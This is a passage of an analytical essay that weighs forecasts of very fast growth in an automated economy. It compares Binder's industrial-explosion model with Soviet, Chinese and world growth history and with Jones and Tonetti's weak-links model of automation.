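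Readers of Binder's posts suggested that chips were the most likely bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even if they cost much more than he assumed, and that an industry with long delays can compensate by expanding more. He also conceded that he had not studied chips in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden within one of the broader industries in his tables.

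The transition model has only 71 industries, and it puts ASML's machines in the same industry as tractors and air conditioners. When the model doubles machinery output within months, it treats all of these as equally easy to expand.

How much a chip shortage would matter depends on how many chips an automated worker needs. At Binder's rate of about 130 workers per eight-processor server, replacing 100 million workers would take about 770,000 servers, or 6 million processors, which the industry could probably make in a year or two. If each automated worker needed a hundred times as much computing power, it would take 600 million processors, and chip production would hold back the buildout for years. Nobody can rule this out, because estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain vary by a factor of about 10,000.

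### The one fully closed economy

The world economy has always been completely closed, unlike the Soviet Union and China, which did some foreign trade. Angus Maddison's tables show world output growing fastest between 1950 and 1973, at about 4.9 per cent a year, a rate that doubles output in 14½ years. Much of this growth came from countries catching up with more advanced ones. Japan grew by about 9 per cent a year while the United States, then the most advanced large economy, grew by about 4. The world's population grew by almost 2 per cent a year, so output per head rose by only about 3 per cent a year.

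Binder explains that the world economy has not grown faster because companies would have no workers to staff many more factories. People therefore consume about four fifths of output, and most investment replaces what has worn out. Slow growth in the past is weak evidence against his forecast, which assumes that factories could make their own workers. Still, no fully closed economy has ever grown at anything like the speed he predicts.

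The next table compares doubling times. The Soviet and Chinese electricity figures are official, and the world figures are approximate. The last two rows come from Binder's models. In the slowest cases, some output goes to consumers.

| | Machines from outside | Whole economy | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| USSR 1928–40 | Many until 1932 | 12–14 years | About 3½ years |
| China 1957–78 | Few after 1960 until the 1970s | 17 years | About 5½ years |
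| World 1950–73 | None | 14½ years | About 9 years |
| Automated economy, first doubling | From the existing economy | – | 4–5 years |
| Automated economy, later doublings | None | 1.2–3 years | 1.2–3 years |

Binder's time for the first doubling of electricity has historical precedent. Soviet power stations generated about 5 billion kilowatt-hours in 1928 and passed 10 billion in 1931. But they started from a tiny base and used American and German equipment. The United States now generates more than 4,000 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and no country generating that much has come close to doubling its output in four years.

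The Soviet figures also cast some doubt on Binder's use of utilities as the best single measure of an economy's size. Soviet electricity output rose almost tenfold between 1928 and 1940, while total output did not quite double, according to most Western estimates. Factories were replacing steam engines and muscle with electric motors, and the power went largely to heavy industry. Binder's measure should work better in the economy he describes, where methods stay the same. But while an economy is shifting towards metals and machinery, its power output can double long before it can produce twice as much of everything.

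The later doublings have no precedent. Soviet industrial production doubled in about seven years in the 1930s. Civilian machinery production doubled in about two and a half, which is within Binder's range, but machinery was a small part of the economy and the new factories had just received foreign equipment. In Binder's model, power stations, mines and railways all have to grow at that rate together, even after the machinery industry is no longer small.

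Forethought expects growth to speed up because robots get cheaper as companies make more of them. It estimates from the cost records of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. Soviet growth slowed after the 1950s, as capital grew much faster than the workforce. Both patterns make sense if growth depends on labour, since robots would add to the supply of labour in a way that Soviet planners could not.

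"Fast" therefore means one thing in the premises of the argument from history and another in its conclusion. The Soviet and Chinese cases show that an economy with little trade can double its output in 12 to 17 years if it starts out poor and has some foreign machines. No historical case, including these two, shows that an economy can double in one or two years without trade.

### Jones and Tonetti on weak links

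The best-known economic case for slower growth is about "weak links", tasks that hold back production because more of everything else cannot make up for them. It has little to do with trade or materials. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) traces the disagreement between the two groups largely to weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert matrices at great speed but still needs a person to decide which matrix to invert. Growth speeds up a lot only when machines have taken over the vast majority of weak-link tasks.

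Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, built a model of this with many tasks, all of them necessary. Suppose AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, and that the country currently spends a share *s* of its output on them. Total output then rises to the following multiple of its old level:

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, whereas in Weitzman's equation it is between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Software is about 2 per cent of American output, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. If AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output, output would rise by about 18 per cent.

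They also estimate that American businesses would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023 if they had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. In their account, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who get better at them slowly, to machines, which improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster. The estimate is shaky because they used a research tool in ChatGPT to measure which tasks machines had taken over, a step they themselves call "heroic".

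Jones and Tonetti then projected growth with two versions of their model. If AI continues the historical pattern of the whole business sector, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 per cent by 2030 and is almost 10 per cent by 2040. Unless people always have to do some of the tasks, income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which means that the model breaks down. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

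Binder replies that people replaced by machines can do the remaining tasks. If people still have to do one task in 20, he argues, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. With *s* at 95 per cent, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only about a 3.6-fold gain.

The two figures differ mainly because the formula keeps the same number of people on the remaining tasks. Suppose a twentieth of all workers did those tasks at first, and everyone else then moved to them and did them equally well. The output of those tasks would rise 20-fold, and total output would rise 20 × 3.6, or about 72-fold. This is even more than Binder's figure, because he assumes that no task can substitute for another. Moving workers would take time, as it did when Soviet peasants became factory workers, and a former accountant might never rewire a building as well as an electrician. But total output could still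 double several times with a few tasks left to people.

Jones and Tonetti's forecasts do let workers move between tasks, so the slow growth they predict has other causes. One is the slow pace of automation. By their estimate, people did 28 per cent of tasks in 2000 and 19 per cent in 2023, a fall of about 1.7 per cent a year. In their model, a fall of 1 per cent a year adds about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth, as long as capital keeps up. If AI sped up automation so much that the share fell from 19 per cent to 5 per cent in ten years, automation would add about 19 percentage points to annual growth.

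The other cause is investment, which in their economy is always 20 per cent of output. The economy starts with capital worth 2.5 years of output, and 5 per cent of that capital wears out each year, so capital grows by only about 3 per cent a year at first. Such an economy can grow fast only if its machines get better. Binder's automated economy grows by making more of the same machines, and it reinvests much more of its output. Owners of machines that could pay for themselves in a few months would have good reason to invest more than 20 per cent. Soviet leaders more than doubled their investment rate within a few years for much smaller returns.

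Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti on a personal blog, attributes nearly all of the disagreement to robots. It predicts that by about 2030 robots will do general work as well as a typical person, and that growth will reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. It reads Jones's slower scenario as implying that such robots will not arrive until the 2040s or later. Its main evidence is that AI systems can complete longer and longer computer tasks, and it asserts without supporting evidence that physical tasks will follow the same path.

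Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity of substitution between tasks stops mattering once the remaining weak links are things like energy rather than human labour. This is only partly right, because a shortage of electricity would still hold back everything else if nothing could replace it. But an automated economy could ease that shortage by building more power stations, as the Soviet Union did, whereas it could not build more people to ease a shortage of human labour.

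Companies and governments might also take years to adopt AI that already works. Binder says this would at worst cause a delay, which is small compared with the uncertainty about whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He accepts that regulation would slow the buildout, but doubts that governments could stop it everywhere.

Binder's calculations do not show whether machines will replace workers in every industry. According to the introductory note to Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, his work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. Jones and Tonetti's figures for the share of tasks that people still do are more relevant to that question, but they stop in 2023, so they cannot show whether the pace of automation has changed since.
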